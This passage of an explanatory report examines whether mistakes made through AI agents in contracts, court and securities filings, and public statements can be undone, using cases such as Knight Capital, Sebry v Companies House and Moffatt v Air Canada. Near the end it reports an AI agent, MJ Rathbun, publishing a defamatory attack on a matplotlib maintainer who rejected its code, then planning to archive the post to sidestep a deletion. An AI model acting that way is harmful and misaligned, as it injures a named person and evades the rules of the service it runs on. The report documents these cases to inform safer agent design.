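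While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. This increased the losses, even though restoring an earlier version is often the safest response to a software fault.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight was left with purchases worth about $3.5 billion and short sales (sales of shares it didn't own) worth about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about 7% of those positions, which suggests that most of its trades were well below the 30% limit. The trades were plainly unintended, but intent didn't matter under the rule. Within days, Knight had to accept a $400 million rescue that gave investors most of the company.

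US exchanges now use price bands to stop most trades that are too far from recent prices, and since 2022 they have generally not cancelled trades made while the bands were working. An agent trading shares therefore has even less reason to count on a later cancellation. But millions of trades at fairly normal prices, which the bands allow, can still ruin a firm, as Knight's losses show.

### Should it be easier to escape?

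The argument for making an agent's contracts easier to cancel is that users can't inspect the agent's reasoning and may not discover a mistake until after the seller has accepted. Sellers of standard goods can also often resell them at little cost. Online shops in the EU have offered withdrawal rights for years, so distance selling can work with such rights in place.

The case for binding contracts is that sellers act on them. The chair supplier may turn away another customer, book a lorry or order more stock. The same principle protects buyers when a seller's software makes the mistake. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and who honoured those prices. A less generous seller might refuse, and a customer who had planned around the quote would then want to be able to enforce it.

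If buyers could easily cancel their agents' purchases, they could also speculate at the seller's expense. Suppose a company's agent buys $8,000 of copper and the company can cancel by blaming the agent. If the price rises by 10%, the company keeps the copper and gains $800. If it falls by 10%, the company cancels and leaves the seller with the $800 loss. The EU gives no right of withdrawal for goods whose price depends on financial markets, and UETA's drafters thought that the act's right to correct errors should not apply if what the buyer received had changed in value.

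For standard goods such as chairs, the best compromise would be to let a buyer cancel promptly if it pays the seller's costs. If the supplier had spent $600 on delivery and collection, the company would lose $600 instead of paying $7,200 for 90 chairs it didn't want. None of the rules above gives a business this right automatically, so the buyer has to agree on it with the seller in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft model terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute has not adopted them. A small company buying from a large supplier's website will rarely be able to negotiate this right, so it should assume that its agent's orders are binding.

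## Can a filed document be withdrawn or corrected?

A filed document is harder to undo than an order for 100 chairs. A supplier can agree to cancel the order because only two businesses are involved, but a registry or court keeps a filed document for other people to read and rely on.

### Four things a filer may want

Suppose an agent files a listed company's quarterly report and gives its revenue as $52 million, when the true figure is $25 million. The company may want to do any of four things:

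- Delete the report, so that nobody can read it.
- Withdraw it, so that it has no further effect, though people may still be able to read it.
- Amend it, by filing a version with the right figure.
- Cancel its consequences, such as purchases by investors who believed the wrong figure.

Deletion is easiest before the registry accepts the document. Clark County, Nevada's electronic filing guide, *Efiler Instructions*, says a filer can correct and resubmit a rejected document or delete it from the queue. After acceptance, registries usually allow amendments but seldom deletions. If a company could erase a false report, an investor who had relied on it would struggle to prove what the report said.

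A filer may need someone else's agreement even to amend a document. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *How do I refile documents that either have errors or missing information?* tells a filer whose document contains a material error to contact its principal regulator, which decides how the filer should correct the error.

### Securities filings in the United States

American companies file their reports through EDGAR, a public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Correct, Withdraw, or Delete a Filing*, SEC staff generally do not correct errors and will not change the text of a filing. A company that reports the wrong revenue figure has to file a corrected version, and both versions normally stay public.

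A company can ask to withdraw a registration statement, which describes securities it wants to offer to the public. It can also ask to withdraw only an amendment to the statement. Under SEC rules, the withdrawn document stays in the agency's public files, together with the request.

The SEC considers deleting a filing only in "very rare and unusual circumstances". The company itself must request the deletion in writing, signed by an authorised legal representative. Even a change to a filing's form type or file number can take several weeks, and the SEC suggests following up only if the change hasn't appeared after eight weeks. An agent could therefore file a document in seconds that the company's lawyers might spend two months trying to correct.

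The SEC treats sensitive personal information differently. If the agent attaches a spreadsheet of employees' social security numbers, the SEC can act on the submission under a rule it adopted to clarify its existing practice. DFIN's *New Rule 15 for Administration of EDGAR*, a summary from a company that sells filing software, lists redaction, blocking a submission's release and removing it from the public site. Removal doesn't delete copies that data companies and readers have already made.

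An amendment also doesn't end the company's liability for the first version, because courts generally judge a statement by what was true when the company made it. Suppose the report appears on Monday and the company corrects it on Wednesday. Someone who bought shares on Tuesday paid a price based on $27 million of revenue that did not exist, and the correction doesn't return their money.

To win a fraud claim, that investor would still have to show, among other things, that the company knew the figure was wrong or was reckless about it. A prompt correction helps the company's defence and reduces the number of people the wrong figure misleads.

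The law is stricter for registration statements. A company is liable for any material misstatement in the text as it stood when the statement took effect, almost regardless of how careful the company was. Correcting a mistake can avoid liability only if the company does it before the statement takes effect.

### Tax returns

Tax authorities expect people to correct their returns. An American who forgets a deduction can file an amended return and usually has three years to claim the refund. A second return filed before the deadline replaces the first.

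Some choices on the original return are harder to change. If an agent mistakenly files a joint return for a married couple, they can generally switch to separate returns only until the filing deadline.

A taxpayer who corrects an honest understatement before the tax authority contacts them about an audit can often avoid the penalty for inaccuracy. A correction made after that contact is generally too late, and the taxpayer can't know in advance when the contact will come.

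Correcting a fraudulent tax return does not undo all the effects of the fraud. The U.S. government normally has three years to assess more tax, but has no time limit if a return was fraudulent. In *Badaracco v. Commissioner* (1984), taxpayers had filed fraudulent returns and later submitted honest amended ones. The Supreme Court held that the amended returns did not start the three-year period, so the government could still assess more tax at any time. An agent's innocent mistake would not remove the time limit.

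### Why the court let a mistaken divorce stand

In *Williams v Williams*, the English case described earlier, a solicitors' firm obtained a final divorce order for the wrong client in 21 minutes. Her lawyers suggested several ways the High Court could cancel it. One was the "slip rule", which lets a court fix its own clerical errors. But the mistake was in the application, which was valid, so the court had made no error by granting it.

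The lawyers also argued that Mrs Williams had never authorised the firm to apply. Sir Andrew McFarlane replied that she had given it general authority to act for her, so the court was entitled to accept the application. The ruling concerned solicitors, but the same reasoning would count against someone whose AI agent submits the wrong form using valid credentials.

Mrs Williams also met every requirement for the divorce. The couple had separated in January 2023, and she had been free to apply for the final order since 21 September. Until the court made that order at 5.35pm on 3 October, the couple could have reconciled and asked it to cancel the earlier conditional order.

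McFarlane did not want to add a third stage to divorce, in which people could return and say they had applied by accident. Even if the order had been voidable, he would have left it in place, because the public interest in certainty far outweighed any reason to cancel it.

This was hard on Mrs Williams. Both sides knew about the mistake within eight days, and there is no suggestion that either had remarried. The court could have protected new marriages by allowing cancellation until someone had relied on the divorce. But newly divorced people would then be unsure for a time whether they were free to marry. The husband already had concerns about his will and his taxes.

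No appeal appears to have followed. The husband's lawyers suggested that Mrs Williams could sue her solicitors for negligence, which might bring compensation but would not restore the marriage.

The firm had already clicked past several screens showing the couple's names, so another warning might not have helped. McFarlane pointed out that people who represent themselves can open only their own case, so they could not have made this mistake. Giving an agent access to one case at a time would offer the same protection.

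A later case shows why courts hesitate to cancel divorces. In *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples* (2024), the court's own computer system had let couples apply a day too early. The New Law Journal reports that at least 11 of those affected had remarried, and courts had made 17 final orders dividing couples' finances. The procedure was defective this time, but the High Court held that the divorces were voidable rather than void, and left them in place.

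### The company that was not in liquidation

Taylor & Sons Limited was an engineering company in Cardiff. On 28 January 2009, a court ordered the winding up of Taylor & Son Limited, an unrelated company in Manchester. The order did not include the company's registration number. An official at Companies House, the UK's company registry, recorded the order against Taylor & Sons on 20 February, according to the High Court's judgment in *Sebry v Companies House* (2015).

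The official had 33 years' experience, but he processed about 200 documents that day, or roughly one every two minutes. The registry's written policy was to reject an order that had no company number, but he searched by name instead, as his colleagues usually did, and overlooked an "s" in the name.

On the day of the court order, staff of the Official Receiver, who handles insolvencies, had already confused the same two companies and telephoned Philip Sebry, the managing director of Taylor & Sons. His solicitor resolved the confusion, but nobody added the correct company number to the order before it went to Companies House.

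The company's accountant noticed the false entry on Monday morning. By 2.39pm, Companies House had removed it completely from its main online services, so the register had been wrong for about three days.

Companies House also sold three bulk data feeds to credit agencies and other businesses, and these had carried the false entry on Saturday. Companies House didn't correct one feed until 10 March. Information already sent through the other two couldn't be changed, so they continued to show Taylor & Sons in liquidation until it actually became insolvent. Taylor & Sons didn't know about the feeds and believed that Companies House had fixed the problem.

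Suppliers had normally let Taylor & Sons pay weeks or months late. When they heard about the liquidation, many demanded immediate payment. One refused to sell the company work gloves until it settled its whole account, and the company paid because its men could not work without them. Its financial controller identified about £794,000 in payments that it would not otherwise have made then. These exceeded the extra £750,000 that its bank had formally agreed to lend the day before the error.

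Corus, the company's largest customer, ended its work with the company on 10 March. A letter of apology from Companies House arrived about eight days later. Sebry forwarded it to Corus, calling it "a bit academic now". The bank refused to lend any more, and the company went into administration, a UK insolvency procedure, on 9 April. More than 250 people lost their jobs, according to the BBC's *Taylor & Sons 'spelling mistake' court battle settled*.

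The judge found that the error caused the company to enter administration when it did. Companies House called no witnesses on this question, and neither side obtained evidence from Corus about why it left. The company was also struggling in the recession, and the judge made no finding about how long it would otherwise have survived. But its suppliers had given it ordinary credit until the error, and the sudden change is hard to explain any other way.

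He also ruled that Companies House owed the company a duty to take reasonable care when recording the order. Sebry had claimed £8.8 million. Companies House began an appeal, then settled on confidential terms before the hearing, so the Court of Appeal never ruled on the duty.

The two cases failed at different points:

| | *Williams* | *Sebry* |
|---|---|---|
| Physically reversible? | Yes, the portal later showed the divorce as cancelled | Yes for the register, no for two of the data feeds |
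| Legally reversible? | No, the divorce was valid | Yes, the registry could remove the false entry |
| Practically reversible? | No | No, suppliers had already withdrawn credit |
| Who had relied on the record? | Apparently nobody | Suppliers, and probably Corus |
| What could the injured side still seek? | Damages from the solicitors | Damages from the registry |

Mrs Williams lost because the law protects people who might rely on a divorce in future. The law favoured Taylor & Sons, but no rule could make a frightened supplier offer credit. For a divorce, an agent should therefore check whether the court can cancel the order. For a company record, it should also find out who receives copies and how quickly they act on them.

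The size of the business also mattered. The judge thought people would not believe a report that a huge multinational was in liquidation, and that a tiny company could quickly contact everyone who dealt with it. Taylor & Sons was well known enough for the rumour to spread, but not big enough for people to dismiss it.

### Withdrawing papers from court

US federal trial courts give parties a clear period in which to withdraw or correct a filed paper. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that wants the other side punished for a baseless paper must first send the other side its request for sanctions, then wait 21 days before filing that request with the court. If the other side withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the party can't file the request.

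The protection has a large gap because judges can raise a problem themselves without waiting 21 days. Federal appeals courts also discipline lawyers under other rules.

Courts have a separate procedure for confidential documents, such as a lawyer's advice to a client, that a party hands over by accident. Once the sender notifies the recipient that the documents are protected, the recipient must return, set aside or destroy them, and may not use them until the judge resolves the claim. The recipient may still remember the contents, but in federal cases the documents keep their legal protection if the sender took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it.

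An agent that sent 10,000 documents without screening them might fail the "reasonable steps" test. A federal judge can order in advance that disclosure in the case will not end the protection. Getting such an order before giving an agent access to the files would make a mistaken disclosure much easier to repair.

### Correcting citations that AI invented

Lawyers have filed documents with court decisions or quotations that language models invented. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 such cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026. A lawyer can ask to replace the false citations, but courts often impose a penalty anyway.

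In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered an immigration brief that cited two nonexistent decisions. One of the lawyers filed a motion to correct the brief, describing the citations as "typographical errors". The real cases he substituted did not support the points in the brief, and he left two misattributed quotations uncorrected. At the hearing, his colleague repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible.

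The Ninth Circuit explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a document containing AI errors, not when they use AI to research or draft it. A false citation in an agent's private draft is therefore harmless if someone catches it before submission. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and required them to disclose any AI use for two years. The court said an honest explanation in their motion to correct might have led to lighter penalties.

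Their clients still won the immigration case. The brief's errors left lasting consequences for the lawyers but did not cost the clients the result.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit considered a reply brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer blamed public legal databases, but the court searched them and did not find the quotations. It fined her $2,500. The court accepted that she may have learned of the errors only when it pointed them out, but said that a lawyer who finds such errors earlier must alert the court immediately and ask to file a correct brief.

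Lawyers may have to pay even when a court accepts their correction. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Oregon appeal in which the court allowed an amended brief but ordered the lawyers to pay just over $8,000 for the work the faulty brief had caused the other side. In a California case, *Noland*, a lawyer proposed refiling a corrected brief as his penalty, but the court fined him $10,000, according to Mondaq's *California appellate courts remind practioners to avoid citing AI hallucinations*.

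The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists prompt admission and correction among the factors that affect the penalty, along with the number of false citations and whether the lawyer kept filing them after a warning. Honesty clearly helps, but the size of the penalty is hard to predict. The California lawyer who offered to refile paid four times as much as the evasive lawyer in the Fifth Circuit. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a severe New York case in which the judge ended the litigation as a sanction, then awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

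A sanction in one court can also count against a lawyer in another. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes a lawyer sanctioned in Wyoming in 2025 over eight invented cases. When he later asked to appear in a different court, the judge cited the sanction and saw no evidence that he had learned from it.

An agent that discovers its own mistake in a court filing should tell the responsible lawyer what went wrong rather than quietly replace the document. It should also keep records that the lawyer can use to explain the error to the court.

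### Patents and early publication

An inventor can normally patent only something new, so publishing an invention before applying can destroy the right to a patent. In the United States, inventors have one year after their own disclosure to apply. In Europe, a disclosure before the application usually prevents a patent, even one by the inventor. The main exceptions are for disclosures that result from abuse, such as a breach of confidence, and for those made at certain international exhibitions.

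Suppose an agent posts a technical description of a company's new pump on the company's website on 1 March, and the company applies for patents on 1 June. The company may still get a US patent, but the web page would normally defeat its European application. Deleting the page on 2 March would not reliably help, because European patent law treats information as disclosed once it is available to the public, even if nobody reads it.

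A patent application filed too early is easier to undo. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing date, and an applicant who withdraws early enough to stop publication can keep the invention secret and apply again later. The applicant loses the early filing date, which matters if a competitor has applied in the meantime. After publication, withdrawing the application no longer keeps the invention secret, and the published application can count against the applicant's own later applications.

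### When not filing does the damage

As with the insurance renewal described earlier, waiting for approval can cause the loss, because a missed deadline can be final. In the lawsuit underlying the Fifth Circuit case, Robert Fletcher had two years after discovering an alleged violation to sue Experian, a credit reporting agency. He disputed the account with Experian in January and August 2021 but didn't sue until January 2024. Even counting from August, he was about five months late, and no amendment could revive the claim.

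In US federal courts, an amended claim about the same events usually counts as if the claimant had filed it on the original date. A claimant is therefore often better off filing an imperfect complaint on time and correcting it later than filing a perfect one after the deadline, when it may be worthless.

Patent applicants usually have 12 months after their first application to file in other countries and keep the original filing date. Some patent offices accept a late filing for another two months if the applicant has a good enough excuse, but others do not.

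Securities filings also have strict cut-off times. EDGAR generally gives a document submitted after 5.30pm Eastern time the next business day's date. If an agent finishes a report at 5pm on the due date and a manager approves it at 5.40pm, the report is late. The SEC's *Request a Filing Date Adjustment* (2024) says that the agency never changes the recorded time of a filing, though it may adjust the date for reasons beyond the filer's control. NASPP, an association for people who run employee share plans, describes such adjustments in *EDGAR Down Just When You Need It?* as rare and mostly limited to technical failures. The SEC has occasionally excused human error, but a company could hardly count on an adjustment because a manager was unavailable.

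Suppose a legal claim worth $50,000 expires at midnight, and an agent has a complaint ready at 6pm. The complaint has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that would cost $2,000 to correct, so filing without review has an expected cost of $200. If there is a 5% chance that nobody will approve it before midnight, waiting has an expected cost of $2,500. The calculation would change if the complaint might reveal a trade secret, because amending it would not undo the disclosure.

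## Can a published statement be taken back?

Correcting a document doesn't make its readers forget the first version. Registries and courts at least keep an official copy that people can check. But most of what an agent writes goes to inboxes, websites and social media accounts, where a correction may never reach the people who saw the mistake.

### Copies, knowledge and legal consequences

Publishing a statement creates copies of it, informs the people who read it and sometimes has legal consequences. Deleting the statement removes a copy, and correcting it may change what some readers believe. Neither necessarily ends the author's liability, which usually depends on what happened before the deletion or correction.

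Suppose the office manager's agent misreads a message about a late delivery and writes that the company's supplier has gone bankrupt. How fully the company can retract that statement depends on where the agent wrote it.

| Where the agent wrote it | Can the company remove the copies? | Can it change what readers believe? | What can the supplier still do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email to one customer | Only with the customer's help | Probably, with a phone call | Sue if it lost business as a result |
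| A post to 5,000 followers | Its own copy, but not screenshots | Only for followers who see the correction | Sue, using a screenshot as evidence |
| A press release | Its own copy, but not those of news outlets | Only if the outlets also report the correction | Sue the company, and perhaps the outlets |

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds each message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, so a cancelled message never reaches the recipient. Outlook can recall a delivered message, but generally only within one organisation. An agent that notices a mistake a minute after emailing a customer can only send a follow-up.

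### The bankruptcy story that came back

In December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The story was true at the time, but it cost some investors a lot of money when it resurfaced in September 2008.

*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes how the old story spread. It apparently appeared in a list of popular articles on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, where Google's news software found it. The page had no date, so Google added the current one, according to The Register (2008). On Monday 8 September, an employee of an investment newsletter searched for recent bankruptcies, found the story and posted a summary to Bloomberg's financial information service.

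Carvalho and colleagues put that post at about 10.53am, when United's shares were trading at $11.85. The newsletter's president gave the time as 10.43, according to ABC7 New York. The price started to fall sharply at about 10.57. By 11.00 it was $3.00, 76% below Friday's closing price of $12.30.

Nasdaq halted trading at about 11.07. The price had already recovered to around $8, although Bloomberg did not report United's denial until 11.16. Some traders had probably recognised the story as old, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents. Trading resumed at 12.30pm and the shares closed at $10.92, regaining about 85% of the fall that day.

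That recovery didn't help anyone who had already sold. Nasdaq announced that all trades between 10.55 and 11.08 would stand and that nobody could appeal, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). The only reversal ABC7 New York mentions is a one-cent trade on a different exchange. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at the lowest price received $3,000 for shares that were worth $10,920 by the end of the day. The correction restored most of the share price, which benefited whoever had bought the shares.

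The effect also lasted longer than the confusion. Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the stock market, airline shares and the oil price to estimate what United's shares would have been worth without the story. United's shares were still unusually low after three trading sessions and reached the estimated level only on the seventh day. Shares in four other large airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down, although the story wasn't about them.

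The researchers could not explain why the recovery took so long. Their model accounts for only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed a week later, so other worries may have contributed. The minute-by-minute fall in United's share price is much harder to attribute to anything else.

It was also unclear whom the sellers should blame. United accused the *Sun-Sentinel* of posting the story with a changed date, while the newspaper's owner pointed to Google's software. A commentator in the ABA Journal's *Will Misdated Report About United Airlines Bring Legal Consequences?* (2008) expected lawsuits from people who had sold before the recovery. Those sellers would have had to show that the newspaper, Google, the newsletter or Bloomberg was legally responsible for their losses, even though none of them had invented the bankruptcy. An agent could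 cause the same problem by reposting an old article without its date, even if everything in the article was true when it was first published.

### How well do corrections work?

Traders watching a falling price have a strong reason to check the facts, but most readers have less at stake. Psychologists have found that a false claim can keep affecting people's judgements after they have read a correction, and call this the continued influence effect.

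*The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment in which participants read an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then says there is no evidence against it. Participants who read both parts still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

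One explanation is that the retraction leaves a gap in the story, because something must have killed the fish. Experiments suggest that people give up a false explanation more readily when they receive a true one. The office manager's agent should therefore write that the supplier's delivery is late because a lorry broke down, not just that the supplier isn't bankrupt.

Researchers disagree about how well corrections work. A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis concluded that attempts to correct false scientific claims failed on average. After the researchers fixed some coding errors, their estimate of the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure mixed measurements of how much a correction reduced belief with measurements of how much belief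 remained afterwards.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, even though the diet worked. When he separated the two measurements, he found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations but left it 0.39 standard deviations above that of people who had never seen the false claim.

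In their reply to that criticism, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend combining the measurements, partly because few experiments report both. But they estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). If people's ratings follow a bell curve, about 65% of those who saw only the claim believed it more than the average person who saw a correction did.

Both sides now agree that corrections help. The figure of 0.39 may be too high, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that studies of ineffective corrections had gone unpublished. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, since the experiments differ so much. An earlier analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020), found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of only 0.05. Corrections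 seem to work only in part, and how much of the misinformation's influence remains depends heavily on the claim and the experiment.

False claims about a person may be easier to correct. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), by Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 mostly dull statements about a man called John. In one experiment, some participants also read that John had kicked his dog in the head, and some of those later read that he hadn't.

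The accusation lowered John's likeability by 1.51 points on a seven-point scale. People who read the retraction still rated him 0.31 points lower than people who never saw the accusation, so the retraction removed about four fifths of the damage. In the other two experiments, where the accusations were that John had an affair and that he cut down his neighbours' tree, the researchers found no clear remaining damage but could not rule out a small effect.

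These results are encouraging, but John was a stranger whom the participants had no reason to dislike. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an accusation against a politician kept hurting him among supporters of the opposing party even after it was corrected. Everyone in the John experiments who needed the retraction also got it within minutes.

Outside a laboratory, getting people to see a correction is often harder than getting them to believe it. Suppose 1,000 people read that the supplier is bankrupt and 300 of them see the correction. If the correction removes four fifths of the effect on each of those 300, the company has undone only 24% of the damage.

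### Retraction, erasure and compulsory publication

Defamation law lets people and businesses sue over false statements that harm their reputations. The claim generally arises once someone other than the victim receives the statement, so deleting it later doesn't end the claim. A quick retraction can still limit the harm and reduce the damages.

Some laws give publishers a stronger reason to retract. In England, a publisher can make an "offer of amends", promising a correction, an apology and compensation. If the victim accepts, the lawsuit ends, though a court may still decide the amount of compensation. If the victim refuses, the offer is normally a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory of the victim. The publisher must make the offer before serving its defence to the lawsuit, so waiting can forfeit this protection.

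Under a California statute, a victim can usually claim only specific financial losses from a newspaper unless they ask for a correction within 20 days of learning about the article and the newspaper fails to publish one within three weeks. The statute protects news publications and broadcasters, so the office manager's company probably couldn't use it for a post its agent wrote.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, for example when an organisation had no lawful reason to use it. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies about the request. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a search engine doesn't have to remove results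 worldwide when it grants an erasure request.

The right to erasure belongs to the person the data describes, not to an author who regrets publishing it. It does not cover information about companies as such, so the supplier could not use it to remove the bankruptcy claim.

These remedies try to reduce the number of copies or change what people believe about them. When an American listed company accidentally gives important secret information to a few investors, the SEC's Regulation FD instead requires the company to give it to everyone else. If an agent emailed the company's unpublished quarterly revenue to one stock analyst, deleting the email would not be enough, because the analyst could still know whether to buy the shares.

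The company must publish the information promptly after a senior official learns of the disclosure and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information was important and not public. The outer limit is 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the official finds out at 5pm on a Friday, the company has until Monday morning at the latest. It does not have to publish if the analyst has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential.

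Publication removes the analyst's advantage over other investors by revealing the secret to everyone. It can't reverse any trades the analyst's clients made before then.

### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

A company can be liable for an automated statement even if it publishes the correct information at the same time. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

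Moffatt booked a flight that day and a return flight five days later, then applied for the discount. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Correcting the chatbot's statement could protect later customers, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets and flown. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

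Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48 with the discount. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Because the loss was a price difference, money could make up for nearly all of it, though Moffatt waited 15 months for the decision.

The case has less legal authority than its fame suggests. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy. A company with a clear and well-documented disclaimer might do better, but a correct page elsewhere on its website may not be enough.

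### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Damage to a person's reputation is much harder to price. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that named him in the title and accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

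Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. A few days later, another program proposed deleting the attack because it broke the rules of a service the agent depended on. The agent, MJ Rathbun, wrote in *The Complexity of Community* (2026) that it would probably accept the deletion "but archive the content elsewhere first". That would have complied with the service's rules while keeping the accusation available.

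The agent's owner, who remains anonymous, eventually came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%. He found that the owner had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh's own correction seems to have done more good than the agent's apology. He spent hours that day writing a detailed reply, and he later said it had worked "for now". He already understood how such agents operate and had time to respond, advantages that many victims would lack.

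Even so, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the attack. His estimate is informal, but it fits the fact that people who followed a link to the accusation didn't necessarily see his reply.

A vague retraction can remove a false quotation but leave readers with a new false belief. The technology site Ars Technica covered the incident using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and admitted the error. But Shambaugh says that some readers took its brief notice to mean that the whole story was doubtful. He asked the site to restore the text and explain exactly what was wrong with it.

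He also asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, not to delete the account, so that a public record of the attack would survive. If an agent discovers that it has defamed someone and quietly removes the post, it could therefore destroy evidence that the person needs.

Shambaugh worries that an employer's AI system might find the post attacking him and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. There is no evidence that this has happened. But correcting the people who have already read the post wouldn't prevent it, because an AI system might later find only the original.

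### Which statements are hardest to retract?

These are unusual cases, and most of what an agent writes is harmless. If it gives a colleague the wrong time for a meeting, a second message usually corrects the mistake. Requiring approval for every message would also recreate the tiresome prompts that people approve without reading. A company could reasonably accept several wrong meeting times a month to avoid those prompts.

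The argument is persuasive for messages like this one, because the recipient is easy to reach, doesn't need to act before the meeting and will believe the correction. It fails when one of those conditions is missing, or when the message harms someone else.

Audience size matters mainly because a larger audience is harder to reach again. The company can telephone one customer about the supposedly bankrupt supplier, but it can't identify everyone who saw a screenshot. However, a small audience is not always safe, as the email to a single stock analyst shows.

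Confidential information is difficult to retract because a correction can help only if the original was false. If an agent sends a customer's accurate medical record to the wrong person, the company can only ask the recipient to delete the file and promise not to discuss it.

A correction protects only people who have not yet acted, so its speed matters. United's shares hit their lowest price about seven minutes after the summary appeared on Bloomberg, and Moffatt booked a flight the same day the chatbot answered. By contrast, a false statement about next year's holiday schedule might do no harm for months.

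When an agent's statement harms a named person, that person has to deal with the damage. If an agent misstates its own company's opening hours, the company loses some customers and can decide how much effort to put into a correction. But Shambaugh had no choice but to spend his own time repairing a statement that someone else's software had made, and the apology didn't give him that time back.

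## What happens when an agent is wrong about what can be undone?

A permission system has to predict whether someone could take back a statement, a payment or a deletion. It can mistake a permanent action for a reversible one (false optimism) or a reversible action for a permanent one (false pessimism). People make both errors too, sometimes because an agent has misinformed them.

### What each error costs

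False optimism removes a check, and the owner may learn that a wire transfer can't be recalled only after trying to recall it.

False pessimism can do harm before an action, because a needless wait for approval can miss a deadline or lose the last hotel room.

Wrongly treating an action as final can also do harm after a mistake, by discouraging people from trying to recover. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier through ACH, the US batch payment system, and tells the office manager that the payment is final. If the manager believes this and doesn't ask for a reversal, the five-day window closes and the payment becomes nearly final. Citibank, by contrast, recovered much of its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders just by asking.

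To compare the costs of the two errors, suppose the earlier agent's permission system misjudges 5% of reversible calls and 5% of irreversible ones. The agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, eight of them irreversible, so on average 0.4 irreversible calls a day run without review. If 1% of calls are mistakes and an irreversible mistake costs $5,000, this false optimism costs $20 a day. The system also sends about 50 reversible calls a day for approval. If each takes a minute to review and the reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, this false pessimism costs about $25 a day.

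The larger cost comes from tiring the reviewer, who now sees about 57 prompts a day, fewer than eight of which matter. If the extra prompts make the reviewer miss half the mistakes among those that matter, the company loses another $190 a day. The figures are invented, but they show how a system that prompts too often can lose money even on the calls it correctly flagged.

Some companies deliberately accept false pessimism. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet asks for a Face ID check on every purchase. Returnable shoes therefore get the same check as a non-refundable ticket. The check is a small burden for someone who buys a few things a week.

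### Replit: the rollback that worked

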